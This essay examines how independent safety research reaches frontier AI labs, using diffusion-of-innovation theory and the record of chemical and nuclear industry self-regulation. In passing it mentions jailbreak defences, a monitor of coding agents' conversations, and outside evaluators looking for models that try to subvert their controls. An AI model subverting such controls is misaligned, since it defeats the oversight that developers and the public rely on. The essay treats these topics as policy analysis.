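# How safety ideas travel from independent researchers into commercial AI development

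## What it means for a company to adopt an outside safety idea

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called labs or frontier developers, get some of their safety methods from people outside their permanent staff. One such method defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. A researcher on a temporary fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked out how to block a whole class of dangerous jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic describes the work as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to its more dangerous models.

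Outsiders publish training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, rules for when a company should hold a model back, and arguments for building a different kind of AI. Labs use some of these, change others and ignore the rest. Explaining why requires first defining "outside" and "adopting". The jailbreak case is hard to classify as outside because Anthropic was funding and mentoring the researcher.

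### Degrees of independence

An independent researcher is someone whose proposal comes from outside the company that might adopt it. Unaffiliated writers have the loosest ties to the company, since they post their arguments online and have no salary, contract or access to protect. If a lab later acts on one of these arguments, it is very unlikely to have planted it. But having no ties also makes these writers easy to ignore.

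Researchers at nonprofits don't work for the labs but often need something from them, such as access. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, recorded that Anthropic had given Greenblatt the same level of access as an employee. He was formally an outsider but could see much of what Anthropic's staff saw.

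University researchers have more security, but some of their money comes from the industry too. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, has paid for work at the universities of Illinois and Toronto, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. How much this compromises independence depends on who picks the topics. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10 million, jointly with other funders, for proposals in four areas that the funders chose. By contrast, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to a fund whose selection process, the company states, its money does not influence. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.)

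Fellows are even closer to the company. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape them over four months. So when a fellow's result is used to protect Claude, the original idea may have come from Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company, so a fellow can be an outsider when the paper comes out and an employee by the time the company uses the method.

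Former employees know how a lab trains and releases its models, still have friends there, and can tailor a proposal to fit. But they may have formed the idea while working there, in which case its adoption is weak evidence that the lab listens to people who never did. In general, closer ties make adoption more likely but also make it weaker evidence of outside influence.

### How far adoption can go

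Adoption is a company's taking up of an outside idea, and it comes in levels.

The lowest is citation. A lab's paper or blog post mentions the idea, which proves that somebody there read it and little else.

The next step is a promise, and the evidence for it is a dated public statement, which is useful only if it is specific enough to check later. "We take outside testing seriously" does not commit a company to anything. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a promise that is easier to check when he said that outside evaluators would get employee-level access.

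A company can then write the idea into policy. The main documents for this are frontier safety policies, which are published plans that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Readers can compare versions of these policies and look for a named person with the power to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that such documents sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

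A company's practice is harder to see from outside. Evidence of it would be a technical account of a working system, results from its use, or testimony from an independent observer who has watched it run. OpenAI, for example, has described a monitor that reads the full conversation histories of the coding agents its staff use and raises alerts about suspicious actions. The index sensibly gives no credit for a research paper on this kind of monitoring unless the company also describes its plans for using the method or reports on its progress.

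The top level is keeping to the idea when doing so hurts the company. Showing this requires an actual case in which a company followed the rule even though that delayed a release, reduced revenue or let a rival get ahead. Such cases are rare, and companies may not disclose them. The record so far is discouraging. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

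That sort of retreat, in which a lab openly rewrites its pledge to match what it intends to do, differs from decoupling, in which a lab announces a policy but leaves its practice largely unchanged. The index includes two plausible examples of decoupling. It reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published danger thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release. It also rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but notes that the company actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Neither example is conclusive, because the reviewers relied on public material and companies' survey answers, which reveal gaps between documents better than they reveal daily practice. These sources can also understate what a company does. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for the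 most extreme risks.

### The routes into a lab

The easiest way to bring an idea to a lab is to publish a paper or a forum post. Anyone at the lab can read it the same day, and it leaves a dated record, but nobody has to respond. Hiring is slower but more reliable, because the lab gains someone who can build the idea and argue for it in meetings.

Fellowships and mentoring lie in between, and they have grown fast. Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers, draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood. Fellows in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme receive $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Influence runs both ways, since mentors give fellows a sense of which problems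 the labs care about.

Evaluation contracts let outsiders test a lab's models or check its methods. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host staff from four research organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, with defined limits on access, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Such evaluators can suggest changes to the people who can make them, and Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

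Public criticism works by embarrassing companies, and its effects are easy to overstate. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* noted that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. A five-month programme with mentors and office space takes more than a few hours to arrange, so the New Yorker investigation may have affected the day of the announcement but is unlikely to have produced the fellowship.

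Besides compelling companies to act, governments can fund research and bring other funders together. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The fund's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total at over £27 million for some 60 projects. Researchers with these grants receive money that came partly from labs, but they don't have to please any one lab to get it.

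### What the labs offer outsiders

Support varies widely between labs. The lab-by-lab summary below combines evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered up to 3 June 2026 with programmes from other announcements.

| Lab | Mentoring | Money or credits | Access beyond the public product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own fellowship; mentors at MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits; backs the Alignment Project | A very limited number of testing partners |
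| OpenAI | Own fellowship; mentors at MATS | Up to $1,000 in credits; $7.5 million to the Alignment Project | Outside assessors it trusts |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors at MATS | Share of a joint call worth up to $10 million | Possible for some grant recipients |
| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release versions of one model, Muse Spark, for outside evaluators |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
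| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found | Downloadable models |

The index also credits Google DeepMind with a safety fund of $5 million to $15 million a year. Both that figure and the description of the access recipients may get come only from a third-party directory of grants, so they deserve some caution. The clearest change since the institute's July 2025 edition is at OpenAI, which supplied one mentor to MATS then and now supplies a large group between itself and Anthropic. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no mentoring or funding to report in either year.

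The four companies in the last row let anyone download their models and study or retrain them, which the leading American labs mostly do not. This helps researchers test an idea, but it doesn't put them in contact with the people who might use it.

Much of the support comes in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of the company's products. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies will contribute up to £200 million to a British government laboratory, all in credits and model access. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they steer recipients towards questions they can study with its products.

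Independent researchers still rarely get deep access to AI companies' systems. The fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced offers a stipend, computing support and mentors, but no access to internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and argues that they are better placed to do conceptual and theoretical research. That argument has some merit, but without deeper access, an outsider's idea about training will usually reach a lab without having been tested on the kind of model the lab sells.

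### Four candidate causes

Four factors might explain which ideas get through. Credibility is the set of reasons a company has to believe a proposer, such as track record, evidence shown or personal acquaintance. Published evidence may carry less of that load than one would hope: Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. (One person coded that small sample, and the true share could be as high as 28%.)

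Compatibility is how well an idea fits the models, training process, products and routines a company already has. A lab can try a new kind of training example within weeks, but it would have to start again to build a new kind of AI.

Regulation can require a practice or lead companies to expect a requirement soon. The index notes that five labs published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

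Peer pressure is pressure to adopt an idea because of what rival companies do or say. Rivals can also discourage a company from adopting one. Navaie treats adopting stricter research norms alone as a coordination problem, because whoever adopts them first is at a disadvantage.

### Why influence is hard to prove

If a lab starts doing something that an outsider proposed two years earlier, the proposal may have been the cause, or the lab may have reached the idea independently. People inside and outside the labs read the same papers, use similar models and run into the same failures, so several of them will often reach the same idea at about the same time. Lab staff may even have had it first and kept it confidential. Companies seldom clarify which happened, because product announcements don't list their sources.

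When a company says where a safety idea came from, its account may be incomplete. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors to a pledge by Anthropic, which Altman matched on 12 September. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic's pledge and the Accord are both plausible causes, and Apollo Research, one of the assessors, has also publicly argued for embedded evaluators. Whether the agreements are judged adequate depends partly on which commitment they are measured against. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of employee-level access, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the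 programme fell far short of the company's promise.

Credit that a company gives voluntarily also needs checking. Anthropic praises its fellow's jailbreak work on a page that invites people to apply for the fellowship, where it has a reason to make the contribution sound large. The praise may well be accurate, but a design document or an account from an engineer who built the safeguards would be stronger evidence.

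Publication dates help show whether a company adopted an outside idea, since a lab cannot have copied what nobody had yet published. Peculiar details also help, because a distinctive term or odd threshold that appears in both a proposal and a company's policy is harder to explain by coincidence than a shared broad principle. Rejected ideas leave much less evidence, because companies rarely announce that they read a proposal and decided against it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a company rejected an idea or never heard of it.

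## What research on the spread of innovations predicts

Social scientists have spent decades studying how innovations spread, such as a new drug among doctors, hiring rules among city governments or a management method among hospitals. There are far fewer AI labs than doctors or cities, and the labs are more secretive, so these findings may not apply to them. But the findings do give reasons to expect labs to adopt some safety ideas and not others. One of the best-known studies also contains a mistake about peer influence that would be easy to repeat when studying AI labs.

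### Attributes that speed adoption

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the study of how innovations spread with *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. Rogers argued that the speed of adoption depends on how potential adopters perceive five attributes of an innovation. Relative advantage is how much better off the adopter is with the new practice than without it. Compatibility includes fit with the adopter's values and routines. Complexity is how hard the practice is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily the adopter can test it on a small scale, and observability is how visible its results are.

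A filter that screens requests to a chatbot does well on most of these criteria. A lab can run it on 1% of traffic, count what it blocks and remove it if customers complain. A promise to hold back a dangerous model does badly, because a company cannot try it on a small scale or observe the accidents it prevents.

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) describes how the antibiotic tetracycline had nearly every advantage when it went on sale in the United States in November 1953. It was chemically similar to two antibiotics that doctors already prescribed. Most of the patients had acute illnesses, so doctors could soon see whether the drug was working. It cost the same as the three competing drugs and had fewer side effects. Doctors were very concerned about side effects at the time, and one competitor's market share had fallen from 38% to 5% in four months of 1952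 after reports of harm. Of 121 Illinois doctors in the data, 105 had prescribed tetracycline within 17 months.

Fast adoption does not show that a practice is good. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite observations of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina. Two-thirds of them gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without checking whether it was viral. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, but prescribing them fitted the doctors' habits. A safety idea could likewise suit a lab well without making its models safer.

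Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles to find out which attributes of an innovation are associated with its adoption. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent relationship with adoption, with more complex innovations less likely to be adopted. A later meta-analysis of information systems research, *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (2014), found that every correlation except complexity's held up across studies. Compatibility and relative advantage therefore have the best support.

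Using these results to explain a single case is risky because the attributes are perceptions, which people revise after making a decision. A manager who has just installed a new system has good reason to call it a good fit. So a claim that a lab adopted an idea because it was a good fit should rest on facts from before the decision, such as how much retraining the idea would require or which products it would slow down.

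### Knowing enough to use an outside idea

A lab can miss a good idea because nobody there recognises its value. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Earlier research had shown that firms that do their own research and development make better use of outside information. On this view, a firm's spending on research produces some discoveries and also improves its ability to use other people's.

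Suppose an outsider publishes a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity. A lab with nobody who studies model internals may never notice the paper. A lab with one such person may understand the method but lack the engineers to rebuild it for a much larger model. A lab with a full team may get it working but leave it out of the product because it slows responses and no customer is paying for it. Safety ideas seem especially likely to fail at this last step, since the theory concerns knowledge that a firm can use commercially.

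If Cohen and Levinthal are right, fellowships and hiring make a lab better at judging ideas from outsiders, in addition to bringing in the newcomers' own ideas. Their theory also predicts that labs with less expertise will rely more on an outsider's reputation, because they are less able to check the evidence. But it makes outside influence harder to prove, since the lab best equipped to use an outsider's idea is also the one most likely to have thought of it independently.

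### Law, imitation and professional norms

Rogers's attributes and absorptive capacity both explain adoption mainly by how organisations judge the idea itself. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), examined why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as each tries to change. They described three pressures towards similarity. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations on which the adopter depends, such as a large customer. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and standards and take them from one employer to the next.

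Peer pressure among labs is closest to the mimetic kind, but it covers several mechanisms that Van den Bulte and Lilien separate. One lab may learn from another's results that a method works. Its staff may feel uncomfortable lagging behind peers whose approval they value. Its managers may fear that a rival will gain an edge, for instance by winning over cautious customers. The practice may also become more useful as more companies adopt it, as a common format for reporting incidents would. Van den Bulte and Lilien warn that these mechanisms often produce identical patterns in the data.

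The causes of adoption can change as a practice spreads. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) traced the spread of civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit, among American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform spread quickly among cities in states that required it and gradually elsewhere. In the early years, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that the first adopters had local problems for it to solve. Later, the same characteristics stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker argued that by then cities were adopting civil service rules because people had come to see them as part of any proper city government.

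The change may have been less complete than that. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, an analysis of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, found that local factors such as city size, the share of foreign-born residents and the length of officials' terms helped determine when and where reform came. So did state-level factors, including whether the state had its own merit system. Local factors could still have become less important over those four decades, but it is hard to argue that later cities adopted reform only because it was fashionable.

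Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, studied the adoption of total quality management, a method for continually measuring and improving an organisation's work, among more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored the method to their own operations to gain efficiency, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning that others came to see them as properly run.

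A hospital that adopts the standard programme for legitimacy has less reason to check whether it works, because legitimacy comes from visibly having it. The hospital may still be sincere, and the standard form may be a good one. In AI, one would expect decoupling among late adopters of this kind, which would publish policies that closely resemble the early ones but change little in practice. Similar policies would be weak evidence of decoupling by themselves, because a law that lists what every policy must contain would also produce them.

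### How one company's decision can tip the others

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how two industries with almost the same views can reach very different outcomes. An actor's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that actor will. It is the point where the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived costs.

Suppose five companies, A to E, are deciding whether to let outsiders audit their models. Their thresholds, meaning how many others must adopt before they will, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. A adopts first, which is enough for B. A and B are enough for C, and so on until all five have adopted.

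Suppose instead that B's threshold is 2 rather than 1 and the others are unchanged. A still adopts, but nobody follows, because B and C each need two earlier adopters, D needs three and E needs four. The industry ends with one adopter instead of five, although the average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2. An outside observer would probably call the first industry responsible and the second indifferent, even though four of the five companies are identical in both.

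In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds for joining a riot that run from 0 to 99. All 100 join, but if the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only one person riots. The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by step *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

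Small changes can have equally abrupt effects when the distribution of thresholds is less artificial. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lay close together, the riot stopped at about six people. Once their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, passed roughly 12.2, almost everyone joined.

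In the stalled industry of five, C, D and E will follow if a regulator or a persuasive new employee gets B to adopt. B might also adopt if it gives A's decision double weight because the two compete for the same staff and customers. Granovetter describes a similar effect in a crowd of 100, where 48 people are already rioting and one man will join once half the crowd has. If he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins too.

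Companies can also abandon a practice one after another by the same logic, a process Granovetter called a reverse bandwagon. Suppose all five companies have adopted the practice, and each keeps it only while the number of others using it is at least its original threshold. If one company drops out, perhaps because its costs have risen, the effect on the others depends heavily on which company it is.

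| First to drop out | Companies that follow | Companies that keep the practice |
|---|---|---|
| A (threshold 0) | E, D, C, B | None |
| B (threshold 1) | E, D, C | A |
| C (threshold 2) | E, D | A, B |
| D (threshold 3) | E | A, B, C |
| E (threshold 4) | None | A, B, C, D |

When A leaves, each of the four remaining companies has only three others following the practice. E needs four, so it leaves too. The remaining three then have two others each, which is too few for D, so D leaves, followed by C and then B. If E had been the first to leave instead of A, the other four would have continued.

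Greve (1995) provides some evidence that abandonment spreads. The study found that radio stations were more likely to give up a strategy when other stations had done so, especially stations they could easily observe. Greve's explanation is that managers could not know how well their current strategy or its alternatives would perform, so they looked to other stations for clues.

The five-company example is a simplification. A company that adopted a practice because others had may keep it after they drop it, because it has already paid most of the cost of building the system or wants to avoid an embarrassing public retreat. The example also assumes that each company can see what the others do, whereas labs mostly see what the others announce. If A publishes a policy and ignores it, B may still count A as an adopter and could start following the practice for that reason. The order of adoption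 also doesn't reveal the companies' thresholds, since the fifth company to act may have needed no example and simply taken longer to get ready.

### Mistaking marketing for peer influence

Companies can move in the same direction without influencing one another, and researchers made a well-known error by overlooking this. The labs' retreat from their pledges to pause may therefore not be a reverse bandwagon, even though it looks like one.

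In the mid-1950s James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel had interviewers ask doctors in four small Illinois cities whom they turned to for advice and with whom they discussed medical practice. The researchers compared the answers with prescription records, which showed when 125 of the doctors first prescribed tetracycline. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became the standard evidence that new practices spread from colleague to colleague. In *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), Burt reanalysed the data and concluded that contagion was not the main cause of the drug's spread. Any contagion seemed to pass more between doctors in similar social positions than between doctors who talked to each other.

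None of this work took account of the drug's marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, under the brand name Achromycin, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year and sent salesmen to visit them. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman said. When doctors named the source that had first influenced them, 57% named salesmen and 7% named colleagues. Colleagues mattered more near the end of the decision, when 28% of doctors named a colleague as their last source of information, more than named any other source.

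Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising to the analysis. They estimated what made a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug more likely to start in a given month. The factors included the share of the doctor's contacts who had already adopted it and the accumulated stock of advertising, based on the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines. They assumed that a quarter of advertising's effect fades every month, so each month's stock was that month's pages plus three-quarters of the previous month's stock.

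When advertising was left out of the analysis, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest exposure to adopters as for a doctor with none. When advertising was included, the effect of peer influence was no longer statistically significant on any of the four measures of exposure. A model with advertising and no peer influence fitted the data about equally well. The number of adopters and the stock of advertising had risen together, so the earlier analyses had probably mistaken the effect of Lederle's advertising for the influence of colleagues.

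Van den Bulte and Lilien borrow an illustration from the sociologist Max Weber. When a shower starts, people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because they are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

The reanalysis does not prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so its estimated effect could include the effects of other things that grew over the same period. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that they might have missed a modest effect of colleagues while doctors were weighing up the drug. Researchers still disagree about these four cities, and in a later model that groups the doctors by city and month, their social networks do contribute to adoption.

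Better data on other drugs suggest that peer influence is sometimes real. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a drug for a viral infection whose chronic form can kill, using records of the sales calls made to each doctor. Doctors could not quickly see whether the treatment was working, and there was little evidence comparing it with the alternatives. Influence between connected doctors remained after controls for marketing, and doctors who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence than those who had only tried it. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* also found that both marketing and contagion affected Manhattan doctors' decisions, though contagion added only about 11% to the effect of marketing.

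The contrast with tetracycline makes sense, because a doctor who can see within days that a familiar kind of drug works has little need for a colleague's opinion. Iyengar and colleagues point out that contagion is more likely when a decision is risky and complex and its results are hard to observe. Most decisions about the safety of advanced AI fit that description, so it is quite plausible that labs influence one another.

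A run of similar announcements is not enough to show that labs influenced one another. Labs updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which would look like imitation from the dates alone. A widely reported accident could also move several labs at once, as could an advocacy group that presses the same proposal on every lab, the nearest equivalent to Lederle's salesmen. There are too few companies to separate these causes statistically the way Van den Bulte and Lilien did with 121 doctors. A claim of peer pressure therefore needs other evidence, such as testimony that managers discussed a rival's move before deciding, or a lab that followed its rivals although the law did not apply to it and no campaign had reached it.

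### Predictions for AI safety ideas

Rogers's attributes imply that a method that fits into a lab's existing training or products should reach daily practice sooner than one that requires a new kind of system, even if the second would make AI much safer. This prediction would be wrong if labs regularly rebuilt their models based on an outsider's argument while ignoring easy improvements that outsiders had already tested.

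The theory of absorptive capacity predicts that, when labs encounter the same idea, those that already employ people working on the problem will adopt it first and adapt it most. A lab without such people might endorse the idea in public, but the theory predicts that it will be slow to build anything. This pattern supports the theory only if the labs hired their specialists before choosing the method, since hiring them afterward shows only that a lab takes the method seriously.

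If AI labs follow the pattern in the civil service and hospital studies, the first to adopt a policy should have their own reasons for doing so and write it to suit themselves. Later policies should be more standard and more often go unfollowed in practice. A legal requirement should change this pattern by bringing in companies that had no interest in the idea. Finding that late adopters had the most carefully tailored policies and the best evidence of using them would count against the theory.

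The benefits of safety ideas are also harder to see than those of tetracycline were. When prevention works, the accident does not happen, so the company sees what it spent but not what it gained. An effective safeguard and an unnecessary one can look the same for years. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company, which lowers the relative advantage for the company that pays. Ideas that address frequent failures should therefore spread faster than ideas aimed at rare catastrophes. For example, a lab can count the attacks that a jailbreak defence blocks in a week.

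Researchers can partly get round this by making the failure visible before it does harm, for example by attacking a model in a controlled test or training one to misbehave on purpose. If observability matters as much as Rogers thought, a proposal with a convincing demonstration should spread further than an equally sound one supported only by argument.

When a safety method's benefits can't be demonstrated, companies have more reason to follow each other or wait for a law, which should make adoption easier to reverse. A method that clearly pays for itself gives every company a threshold of zero, so no company should drop it just because a rival does. If use of a costly safeguard against a rare disaster depends on what rivals do, the safeguard should start to disappear soon after a leading lab abandons it, unless the law requires it. If a lab kept such a safeguard for years after its main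 rivals had publicly dropped theirs, with no legal duty to do so, that would be strong evidence against the threshold account of that lab's behaviour.

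## Safety codes in the chemical, manufacturing and nuclear industries

Companies in older industries have also promised to take costly precautions that the law did not require, and researchers have had decades to check whether they kept their word. Three of these voluntary standards are useful comparisons for AI. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but joining may have led members to pollute more. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a site's effects on the environment. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has a reputation for transforming the industry's safety.

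### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites industry polls which found that people did not tell chemical companies apart unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Bhopal had therefore damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it, and none of them could repair the damage alone. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries, like this one, that the public and government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

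Responsible Care originated within the chemical industry in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices for matters such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and protecting workers.

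The codes prescribed actions for companies but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

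### Free riding and adverse selection

A code like this might fail because each company can profit more by leaving the safety spending to others. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each can spend $10 million on safety. Each company that does so improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $3 million to each of the ten. If they all spend the money, each gains $30 million, for a profit of $20 million after its own spending. But a company that leaves the spending to the other nine gains $27 million and pays nothing. Every company has the same reason to hold back, and if they all do, none gains anything.

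Free riding means benefiting from other companies' efforts without contributing. A company with a much larger stake in the industry's reputation than most may contribute even if the others don't, and King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example.

When nobody checks whether companies follow a code, those with poor records may be especially keen to join, because they have the most to gain from a badge that makes them look like everyone else. Economists call this adverse selection. Once a company has the badge, its critics may also watch it less closely, which makes it easier to cut back on the work the code requires.

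There were also reasons to expect Responsible Care to succeed. The association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where companies could share techniques that cut pollution and saved money. Chief executives whose companies lagged might be embarrassed in front of their peers, and managers might come to believe in the code.

### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database where American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could see how members performed before the programme began. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

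In 1990, the programme's members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and polluted more than companies making similar products. That fits adverse selection but doesn't prove it, because the association had required all its existing members to take part. The companies that joined later did not pollute noticeably more than those already in the programme.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which removes stable differences between companies by comparing each company with itself over time. With this model, they could estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but they are more confident that it did not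 speed it up.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully claim great progress. The industry also began improving faster after 1990, but members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning critics' attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

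In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

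Their method tries to account for companies choosing whether to join. For each plant, it uses the characteristics of the company's other plants to predict whether the company will take part. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the reasoning with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant pollutes more once such pressure has brought Dow into the programme, the programme is the likely cause. The method works only if cleaning up one plant does not make it much easier to clean up another.

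The earlier draft used a smaller sample and found an increase in pollution in only some of its models, so the size of the increase is less certain than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution.

### Adding outside certification

The association changed the programme in response to such criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that by October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. The most obvious flaw in the original design was the lack of outside checks, so the new requirement was a good test of whether adding them would be enough.

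Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the program introduced third-party certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach to study the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

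These results suggest that an outside auditor is not enough to make a weak code work. One plausible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without requiring pollution to fall. The results do not rule out a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are too rare to measure precisely.

### ISO 14001 and the theory of clubs

The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards institutions, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. The organization already had a successful standard for quality management and wanted a similar one for the environment. Multinational companies had a large part in writing ISO 14001.

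To be certified, a site must review its environmental practices, carry out an action plan, assign responsibility to particular people and have a way to correct problems. A company may declare that it meets the standard, but the organization strongly encourages outside audits, and certified sites have another audit every year. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not require a site to show that it pollutes less.

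In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash explain why a company might still pay for certification and take it seriously. They treat a voluntary standard as a club whose members pay to join and to follow its rules, and in return share its reputation. Economists call this reputation a club good because one member's use of it leaves just as much for the others, but the club can exclude non-members.

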